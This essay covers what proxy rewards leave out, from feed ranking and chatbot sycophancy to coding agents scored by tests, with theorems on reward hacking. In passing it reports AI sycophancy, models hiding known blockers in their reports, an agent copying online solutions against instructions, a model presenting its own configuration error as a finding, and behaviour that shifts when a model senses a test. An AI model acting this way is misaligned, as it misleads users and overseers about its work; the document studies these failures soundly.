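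Despite these results, thumbs-up ratings may still have contributed to the GPT-4o episode. The three models learned from fixed, published sets of comparisons, while OpenAI rewarded a much larger model for the reactions of ordinary users. Example answers can also come from existing models, as some of OpenAI's do, so fine-tuning may pass on habits that an older model acquired from preference training. But the study suggests that removing user feedback would not remove sycophancy. Developers would also have to check the example answers they choose.

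### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Social feeds depend on reactions even more directly. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) examined whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

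Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions it expressed and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Some took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

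The list in time order already reflects people's choices about whom to follow, so the comparison shows what the ranking adds to those choices. The table gives the effect of engagement ranking relative to time order, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 | – |
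| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking was slightly better than time order at choosing tweets that people wanted, but worse for political tweets. In an earlier version of the paper, posted under the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report average ratings on a scale from −1 (unwanted) to 1 (wanted). Political tweets scored 0.47 under engagement ranking and 0.52 in time order. Users therefore wanted much of what either method showed them. The loss was small but still notable, because Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

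The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study covered only the top ten tweets at particular moments. It also cannot show lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months. A later study gives the main result some support. It found that the ranking on X (formerly Twitter) favours posts that provoke anger, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.

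### Reactions in the moment

People's reactions can differ from their considered preferences because attention is partly automatic. Suppose a user stops at 60% of the angry arguments in her feed and 30% of the local news, but would choose more news if asked. A program that ranks posts by how likely she is to stop will put the arguments first. If the program measures time spent instead, two minutes on a post count the same whether she enjoyed it or was appalled by it.

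User ratings can leave out something people care about when its effects appear only later. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an answer praising her business plan may not find out for a year that the plan was poor. By then she is unlikely to change the rating, so the data probably won't include her loss. A chatbot could predict her reaction perfectly and still give her harmful advice.

People's general wishes for AI also differ from their ratings of a conversation they have just had. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain then created several versions of GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the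 ordinary model and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic version.

In two further experiments, about 400 people either discussed contested policies with one of the versions or got feedback from it on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary model. A company choosing between the versions by user ratings would therefore have rejected the most accurate one.

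The sycophantic versions did not get better ratings than the ordinary model either. With about 50 people per version in each experiment, small differences could have gone unnoticed. The accurate version also did not produce detectably better emails. People who discussed policies with it were more likely to lose confidence in their views than those who used the ordinary model, and some may have disliked this even if the doubt was justified. The experiments do not show whether people would have come to value the accurate version after it saved them from a serious mistake.

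### Are stated preferences more reliable?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. Survey answers may fail to predict behaviour, and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Results can also depend on the method used. In Minnesota, a survey and a driving simulator produced opposite results about waiting at ramp meters. People asked about their feeds may describe the reading habits they wish they had.

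Milli and colleagues also tested what ranking by stated preferences would do. They picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had rated. Compared with engagement ranking, the new list contained less anger and partisanship and made readers happier. But it did so almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed built this way could give people what they ask for while isolating them further from their opponents.

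The researchers had broken ties between equally rated tweets at random. Choosing the less hostile tweet instead greatly reduced the attacks on the other side that people saw, without showing them more tweets from their own side. This adds a value that the users' ratings did not contain, so someone other than the user has to decide that it matters. The test had few tweets to choose from, about half of them selected by engagement ranking. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side.

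Companies can usually use both clicks and surveys to rank posts. Survey answers are scarce and therefore harder to predict from, and a platform that sells advertising has a reason to keep people scrolling. Still, Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can help retain users. Another study they cite found that moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce likes and shares.

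Northwestern University (2026) describes a similar, longer experiment. Researchers compared a feed ranked by engagement and a feed in time order with one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters, and more to constructive discussion. They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The new feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people continued to enjoy the platform.

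### Measures besides approval in 2026

Chatbot developers now test for some harms that approval ratings miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes mental health tests with simulated users, checks for factual errors in cases that real users had flagged, and tests of whether the model deceives people about its work. The word "sycophancy" does not appear in its headings on health, factual errors or alignment, although some of these tests may capture part of it.

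Anthropic includes user wellbeing in its standard safety tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results on the standard tests compared with the previous model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports mental health results similar to those of Opus 5. Wellbeing tests come closer to measuring what the reward function omits than a thumbs-up does, but a company still has to decide what a good conversation with a distressed person looks like.

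Good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which investigators examined Claude's internal activity for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. They linked such signs to a concrete choice or action in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so nobody can correct the scores for it.

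A related problem is that models sometimes leave out known obstacles when they report on their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this, which it calls "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both new models were more likely to do this than GPT-6 Astra. A user may prefer the tidier report until she discovers what it left out. It is unknown whether training on approval caused the omissions, and a similar fault can arise in coding agents that developers score with automated tests.

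Users' reactions still influence what developers do next. Much of the feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that upcoming releases would prioritise making models "nice to work with". That could mean following a user's intentions more closely, which would be an improvement. It could also mean a warmer manner, but a 2026 paper in *Nature*, cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

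Measuring sycophancy does not fully solve the problem either, because models can then be optimised for the measure. If a test counts only the correct answers that a model abandons under pressure, a model can score perfectly by never changing an answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can make models worse at revising their answers when they should. A better test would also include users whose objections are right and count how often the model corrects itself.

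## Coding agents trained and graded on tests

People can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is good, but a computer can check whether a program gives the right output. Developers rely on such checks to train and grade coding agents, which are language models that read a project's files, edit them and run commands. An automated test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If a change f faces n tests, with inputs xᵢ and expected outputs yᵢ, a common reward is

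R(f) = 1 if f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for all n tests, and 0 otherwise

Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tests are convenient because they run quickly, work on any number of attempts and don't require anyone to read the code. They also remove the need for the reward model that chatbot developers train on people's preferences. But R depends only on outputs, so code that nobody can follow can get the same reward as clear code. Wang and colleagues call such rewards narrow because they don't take into account how a model arrived at a result.

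In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Maintainers want readable, documented code that reuses what the project already has and follows its conventions. Projects write some of these requirements down in guides. Others go unstated until somebody objects to a pull request that breaks them, as the rule about groceries did in Santilli's classroom.

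### The same work graded twice

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with a human review of the same code. It used 18 issues, which are requests to fix or add something, from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Maintainers had already resolved all 18, each in 20 minutes to four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours.

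METR gave the issues to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The agent could not see the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions, and METR ran those tests on the agent's code afterwards. METR's staff then reviewed one randomly chosen attempt at each of 15 issues. They looked for five kinds of fault and counted an attempt as fit to merge only if it had none.

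One of the issues asked for a function that extracts part of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. A computer may store one visible character as several units. The emoji of a family of four, for example, is stored as four people and three invisible joiners. JavaScript's built-in function counts the stored units, so it can cut an emoji in half. In one of the maintainers' tests, the text consists of a tulip, a family and a pointing hand, and the new function must return the whole family as the second character.

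The agent's function passed all 26 test cases. METR's reviewer found that it did the same job as the maintainers' version but was wordier. The maintainers' code calls the project's existing function for counting visible characters, while the agent wrote its own. The agent also added input type checks that the reviewer considered redundant. One line of the agent's code handles a character count of zero, although its counting method always returns at least one.

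| Check | Result for the agent's function |
|---|---|
| Maintainers' test cases | All passed |
| Core functionality | No fault |
| Tests submitted with the change | Inadequate |
| Documentation | Missing or below the project's standard |
| Formatting, style checks and types | Fault |
| Other code quality | Fault |

The reward R would be 1, the same as for the maintainers' own version. METR's manual score was 0, and the reviewer estimated that the change needed 15 minutes of work before it could be merged. The duplicated counting does no harm at first, but a maintainer who later finds a mistake in how the project counts characters has to know to correct it in two places.

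### What the reviewers found

Across all its attempts, the agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. Four of the 15 changes that METR reviewed had passed, and none of the 15 was fit to merge. The faults were:

| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
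| Documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style checks or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality | 64% | 50% |

The last column is very rough because only four changes passed, so each accounts for 25 percentage points. But apart from faults in core functionality, faults were about as common among changes that passed as among those that failed, as we would expect if the tests did not measure these qualities.

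Some of the requirements were missing from the agent's instructions too. METR did not tell the agent to document new code the way the project does, so an agent could fail to do this without disobeying an instruction. But METR did tell it to run the project's formatting checks, and three of the four passing changes still had formatting faults.

Tests can also leave out behaviour. Another issue asked for a function that applies an operation to every element of a list. The agent's version skipped gaps in the list and returned the list, while the maintainers' version did neither. The issue did not specify either behaviour and no test covered them, so the differences did not affect the score.

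In other cases, the tests checked for behaviour that the request barely indicated. One user of the hypothesis library wanted it to recognise type aliases, which are new names for existing types. The maintainers' tests required that any custom rule a user had registered for an alias override the default. The request did not mention custom rules, though a comment below it advised treating aliases much like a related feature. The agent always applied the default and failed two tests.

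METR excluded several attempts in which the agent found the maintainers' solution online, although it had been told not to look at later code. Exploiting a loophole by copying the answer is usually called reward hacking, whereas the agent that wrote the emoji function had solved the problem it was given.

### Maintainers review a benchmark

METR's staff did not maintain the two projects, so they could have misjudged what the maintainers would accept. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR therefore asked maintainers themselves. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that AI companies had often cited to show their models' progress. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, the benchmark consists of 500 fixes for real bugs, most of them simple, in twelve popular Python projects. Its builders kept only fixes that maintainers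 had merged and that changed the project's tests.

Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 of the original human fixes. METR didn't tell them which were which. It asked them to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any, so the standard on that point was lower than in 2025.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, though the projects had already merged all of them. METR treated this rate as a measure of how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were, and divided the AI results by it. A model whose changes maintainers would merge 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

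METR's published differences imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues on average, and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%. The adjustment raises the merge rate to about 33%, which leaves a gap of 24 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so how well passing the tests predicts a merge depends a good deal on the project.

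METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are less stable than the merge rates, because most of the benchmark's tasks take people similar amounts of time.

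### Omission or weak tests?

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and the reasons correspond to different faults in the reward. If a change passes the tests but does not solve the problem, or breaks something elsewhere in the project, the tests measure correctness badly and adding more would help. If a change works but is verbose or ignores the project's standards, the tests leave out something the maintainers care about, and further tests of the code's output would not capture it.

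Both kinds of rejection occurred, but their proportions differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is equally good. Overly strict tests seem to have had little effect on METR's results. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one.

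Neither METR study shows that training on tests caused the poor code quality. Both graded finished models, and neither compared a model trained on tests with the same model trained some other way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have written poor documentation before it received a reward for passing a test. The studies do show that a test-based reward would have given full marks to code that maintainers would reject, so it would not have trained the model to improve that code.

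### Epoch AI's own work in late 2026

Models have improved greatly since METR's maintainers reviewed them, but a gap between benchmark scores and usable work remains. Epoch AI has tested for this gap using jobs its own staff do, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and research planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks. Staff graded the results against a rubric, using the same standards they apply to one another.

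The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

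Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, so the index alone would not show this difference in the quality of their work.

Qualities that benchmarks omit may explain part of that difference, but the index also averages over very different skills. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an earlier OpenAI model beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. One model can therefore match another overall by being better at mathematics, which hardly matters for designing a chart. Epoch's results also depend on a small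 number of tasks and on its own taste in graphics and prose.

An agent can have a high average score even if its work is rarely ready to use. Suppose a change has to meet five requirements, and an agent meets each 80% of the time, independently of the others. It meets 80% of the requirements on average, but only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its changes meet all five. At 95% for each requirement, the share rises to 77%. Small improvements can therefore suddenly make an agent useful for a job. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

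### How serious are the faults?

A defender of tests can reply that human reviewers are no more reliable. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged. Some of those rejections may reflect standards that have risen since the merge, and others may reflect one reviewer's preferences. METR split the scikit-learn changes between two maintainers, so the study cannot show how often two experts would agree on the same change. A reward that copied one maintainer's decisions would also copy that person's quirks.

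But inconsistent reviewers can't account for the whole gap. METR also tried a looser standard, which counted a change as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard. The AI models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so the maintainers were not just rejecting nearly finished work over details.

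Repair time is a better argument for the agents. METR's 2025 reviewers estimated that the four changes that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, compared with the 1.3 hours that maintainers had typically spent on an issue. An agent that does two-thirds of the work is worth having. The estimates were rough, though, and the reviewers could compare the agent's code with a finished solution. A maintainer with a new issue has no such solution and must find the faults before fixing them. Earlier in 2025, METR had reported that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, and it thinks the need for such repairs may be part of the reason.

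Agents in these studies also got one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompts and a chance to respond to feedback would remove many of the faults, which it does not regard as a limit on what the models can do. But a person would still have to supply, through that feedback, the requirements that the tests left out.

The standards could change. If agents come to do most of the maintenance, documentation written for people might matter less, and maintainers may adjust what they accept as they see more code written by AI. METR raises this possibility but considers it somewhat unlikely that such qualities will stop mattering, since they seem useful to anyone working on a large and complex project. Its examples come from mature projects with hundreds of contributors. Someone writing a script to use once may care only whether it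 runs, in which case the tests leave out very little of what she cares about.

### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can add some of the missing criteria to the reward. Formatting is easy, because a project's own style checker can grade it automatically. For qualities that no program can check, developers can write a rubric and have a language model apply it to each change. The reward then becomes

S(f) = Σ wₖcₖ(f)

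where cₖ(f) is 1 if the change f meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion.

A rubric for the emoji function might have four equally weighted criteria: it passes the maintainers' tests, comes with its own tests, has documentation and follows the project's format. The agent's version meets only the first, so it scores 0.25. Training on this rubric would reward improvement on the other three, which a test-based reward did not. But the model could reach 1.0 by correcting the format, writing a page of padded documentation, and adding tests that only check that the function exists, which would count because that criterion is badly measured. It could also keep its duplicate counting code, because the rubric omits reuse.

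METR's five categories have the same limitation. The 2025 reviewers chose them to capture the most obvious problems and warned that a code change with none of those problems might still have others. A maintainer who writes a rubric can include only the requirements she thinks of, much as the UPS engineers first wrote down only what they knew about a good route.

Whether models learn to exploit a rubric also depends on who applies it. People are too slow to grade all the attempts that training requires, and METR considers it an open question how well language models can replace them. Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the methods that a model can learn to manipulate, for instance by finding the grader's blind spots or concealing errors. Their list does not measure how often this happens or whether models trained with a rubric still write better code than models trained on tests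 alone. At Epoch, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A grader with that preference could reward an agent for writing like the grader.

A development team could check for this during training by regularly giving maintainers a sample of the highest-scoring changes without showing them the rubric. If the scores keep rising but the maintainers merge no more of them than before, the model is learning to satisfy the rubric without writing better code. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes would suggest what to add to the rubric.

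## Why more optimisation can lower the true value

An optimiser will give up a value left out of its objective whenever doing so raises the score. Leaving the value out does not always harm that value, though. For example, a coding agent can pass more tests without writing worse documentation, and a van can drive fewer miles without reaching a pharmacy late.

### Speed and comfort on a budget of ten

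Suppose a transport system has ten units of staff time to divide between speed x and comfort y, so x + y ≤ 10. The true value is √x + √y. Square roots give diminishing returns, so the first unit of comfort adds 1 while the fourth adds only 0.27. People tuning the system by hand settled on x = 4 and y = 4, which leaves two units unused. They then switch to an optimiser that maximises only speed.

| Speed x | Comfort y | True value √x + √y | True value if ln x + ln y |
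|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 2.77 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | no lower limit |

The optimiser first uses the two units of slack. Speed rises to 6, comfort stays at 4, and the true value rises to 4.45. A trial at this stage would correctly show an improvement. After that, the optimiser can only increase speed by reducing comfort. At (6, 4), an extra unit of speed adds about 0.20 to the true value, but the lost unit of comfort subtracts 0.25, so the true value starts to fall. By (9, 1) the system is no better than the hand-tuned one, and at (10, 0) it is clearly worse. The optimiser's own score doesn't show this decline because speed has risen throughout.

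The best division is (5, 5), worth 4.47. If the hand-tuned system had started there, optimising speed would have made it worse from the first step. A system that started at (1, 9) would have improved for a while even without slack, because it had far too little speed. So an optimiser's early gains depend on how wasteful or lopsided the old system was.

Logarithms suit values that people cannot do without. With ln x + ln y, the true value has returned to its starting level by (8, 2), and it falls without limit as comfort approaches zero.

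### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. They describe the world by L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). People want more of each attribute, and the true utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in all of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also strictly increasing in every attribute, limits how much of everything people can have at once. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.

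The designer gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot changes the world gradually, always obeys the constraint, and raises the proxy towards its highest possible value. In the budget example, C is x + y − 10, the proxy is x, and the floor for comfort is zero.

If this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Otherwise the robot could increase the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resource to raise a measured one. The final state need not be bad, though. If comfort cannot fall below 2, the optimiser stops at (8, 2), which is better than the hand-tuned start when the true value is calculated with square roots.

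The main theorem gives exact conditions for a bad ending. It concerns the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

This set is compact if it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the set is compact for every u if and only if the following guarantee holds: for every level u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimising the proxy drives the true utility to u or below whenever bₖ < B.

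The logarithmic example meets the condition if we measure both attributes on a log scale, as a = ln x and b = ln y. Then U is a + b and C is eᵃ + eᵇ − 10. Neither a nor b can exceed ln 10, so in a state worth at least u, neither can be below u − ln 10, and the set of such states is bounded. The optimiser ends with a lower true value than the hand-tuned system if comfort can fall below 2, and with a negative true value if comfort can fall below about 0.1.

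Compactness ensures that, for any level u of true value, one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly, provided its floor is low enough, and raise a measured one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. If the robot keeps raising the proxy, the true value eventually falls below u and stays there.

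For the converse, suppose the set is not compact for some u. Then an attribute can rise or fall forever while the true utility keeps returning to at least u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this to construct a proxy that the robot can fully optimise, along a particular path, without ruining the outcome. For example, if U = x + y and comfort has no lower limit, the robot can trade one unit of comfort for one unit of speed forever, and U stays at 10.

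Diminishing returns rule out such endless exchanges if the utility that an attribute adds per unit of shared resource keeps shrinking towards zero as the attribute grows. This result also assumes that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that every unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community wellbeing. The true utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best feed scores 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. Suppose the feed starts with 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement and 6 for each of the others, for a total of 18. A program that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each. If the other two fall to zero, the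 total is about 14.1. In the researchers' simulations, the true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

### Which real cases fit?

The theorem applies only if the measured and omitted values share a resource, the omitted value can fall far enough, and the optimiser keeps going. The earlier cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Omitted value | Shared resource | What happened to the omitted value |
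|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota ramp meters | Time on the ramp | Room at the bottleneck | Waits reached 20 minutes or more at some ramps |
| First UPS program | Early deliveries to shops | The driver's day | Some moved to the end of the day |
| Boston school hours | Families' routines, omitted or underweighted | The hours when buses are free | 17 schools would have opened at least two hours earlier |
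| 1995 elevator simulation | Riding time | The cars' time | It improved along with waiting |
| Coding agents | Documentation and readable code | None established | Unknown |

The ramp meters fit best, because holding a car on the ramp kept the freeway moving and no rule limited the wait until Minnesota adopted its four-minute cap. In the UPS and Boston cases, the possible loss had natural limits, because a package still arrived the same day and no school would open in the middle of the night. But losses within those limits were still large enough that drivers found the routes unusable and parents rejected the hours.

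Rides in the elevator simulation may have become shorter only because the older dispatchers were inefficient enough to leave room for shortening both waits and rides. If so, once that room was used up, optimising waiting time further could have made rides longer.

For coding agents, the theorem gives less reason to expect harm. Rewarding an agent only for passing tests will reduce documentation only if writing it uses effort or space that would have helped the agent pass. METR's results do not show whether it does.

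Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also assumes that attributes change smoothly, whereas school opening times come in steps. Their theorem describes where optimisation eventually ends, but does not estimate how long it takes to get there.

### What a bonus does to unmeasured work

Economists had studied a similar problem in how employers pay workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considered employers who can measure only part of what their workers do. One of its examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which standardised tests did not cover.

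In the simplest version, a worker puts effort into a task that the employer can measure, with some random error, and another that the employer cannot measure at all. B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The worker's private cost of effort is C. C₁₂ measures how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of adding effort to the other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task's own cost rises. The denominator reduces the bonus when the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ²). With perfect measurement, the denominator is 1.

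Suppose effort on either task is worth 1 to the employer and measurement of the first task is perfect. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, with C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.8, the best bonus is only 0.2, and it would be negative if the unmeasured task were valuable enough. If effort on one task makes the other easier, with a ratio of −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5. The employer should pay more than the measured work is worth in this case because the bonus also increases effort on the unmeasured task.

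For some jobs, paying no bonus is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a home renovation in which the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how carefully he works, and a job done without care is worthless. Suppose the builder doesn't mind working up to eight hours for fixed pay, and that t₁ hours spent on care and t₂ hours spent on finishing promptly make the job worth √(t₁t₂). With no bonus, he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so the owner can ask for four hours of each and get a job worth 4. With a bonus for finishing promptly, every hour he spends on care costs him money. He might now work ten hours, but he spends them all on speed and the job is worth nothing. Paying no bonus is best even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

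Holmstrom and Milgrom found that pay in fast food fits their theory. Franchise owners kept at least 90% of their restaurant's sales revenue after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. An owner also profits from keeping the restaurant in good condition, whereas a manager with a strong sales bonus might neglect its upkeep. Other differences between the two groups could explain part of the pattern.

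The fixed wage works because people are willing to do some useful work without a bonus and follow instructions about how to do it. An optimiser has no such willingness unless its designers build it in. A reward function that gives every policy the same score rates useless policies as highly as useful ones.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. Each quality i of an agent's work has a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a reward weight rᵢ if it covers that quality. The agent behaves as if the weights were

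λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for qualities that the evaluation covers, and
(1 − λ)wᵢ for those it omits

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. With a limited budget of effort and diminishing returns, the agent's work is always worth less than the best work it could have done.

The work can still be better than before. In the budget example, suppose speed and comfort each have a true weight of 1, and the evaluation rewards only speed, also with a weight of 1. If λ is one half, the agent chooses (8, 2), which is worth 4.24, less than the best possible 4.47 but more than the hand-tuned system's 4. The agent does worse than the hand-tuned system only if λ is above two thirds. Wang and Huang call the shortfall from 4.47 reward hacking, although many owners would be pleased with the change.

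They also argue that evaluation will cover a shrinking share of what matters as agents get more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, ten tools give 55 qualities and a hundred give 5,050. A team that runs five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. But this count gives trivial and vital interactions equal weight, and a single test of a whole task can check many interactions at once.

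### Is any incomplete proxy safe?

Instead of asking where optimisation ends, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether improving the proxy could ever make things worse. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

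If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no step that raises the proxy can lower the true reward. The speed proxy is hackable because moving from (6, 4) to (9, 1) raises speed and lowers the true value.

Some omissions pass this test. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen loses at most 1 and every gain in the proxy is worth at least 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

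The safe case depends on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it alone. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen, every time, scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the proxy that omits the kitchen is now hackable too.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule in environments with finitely many states and actions, for policy sets that leave room to vary the probability of every action slightly. If neither the proxy nor the true reward gives every policy in such a set the same score, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. Limiting the agent to policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy doesn't help.

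Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so a reward function is like a tilted plane over these frequencies. If the proxy and the true reward tilt in exactly the same direction, they rank all policies the same way. If the directions differ even slightly, some change in the frequencies raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and a rich enough set of policies includes two that differ by such a change.

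With a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. But the proof constructs the proxy by gradually altering the true reward until two policies tie, so a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't use this method.

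The same paper extends the problem to wrong models of the world. It calls two models exploitable if, under the same reward function, one ranks policy π above π′ and the other ranks them the opposite way. If policies can depend on the time step, every pair of models that rank policies differently is exploitable, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. UPS's faulty maps caused this kind of error.

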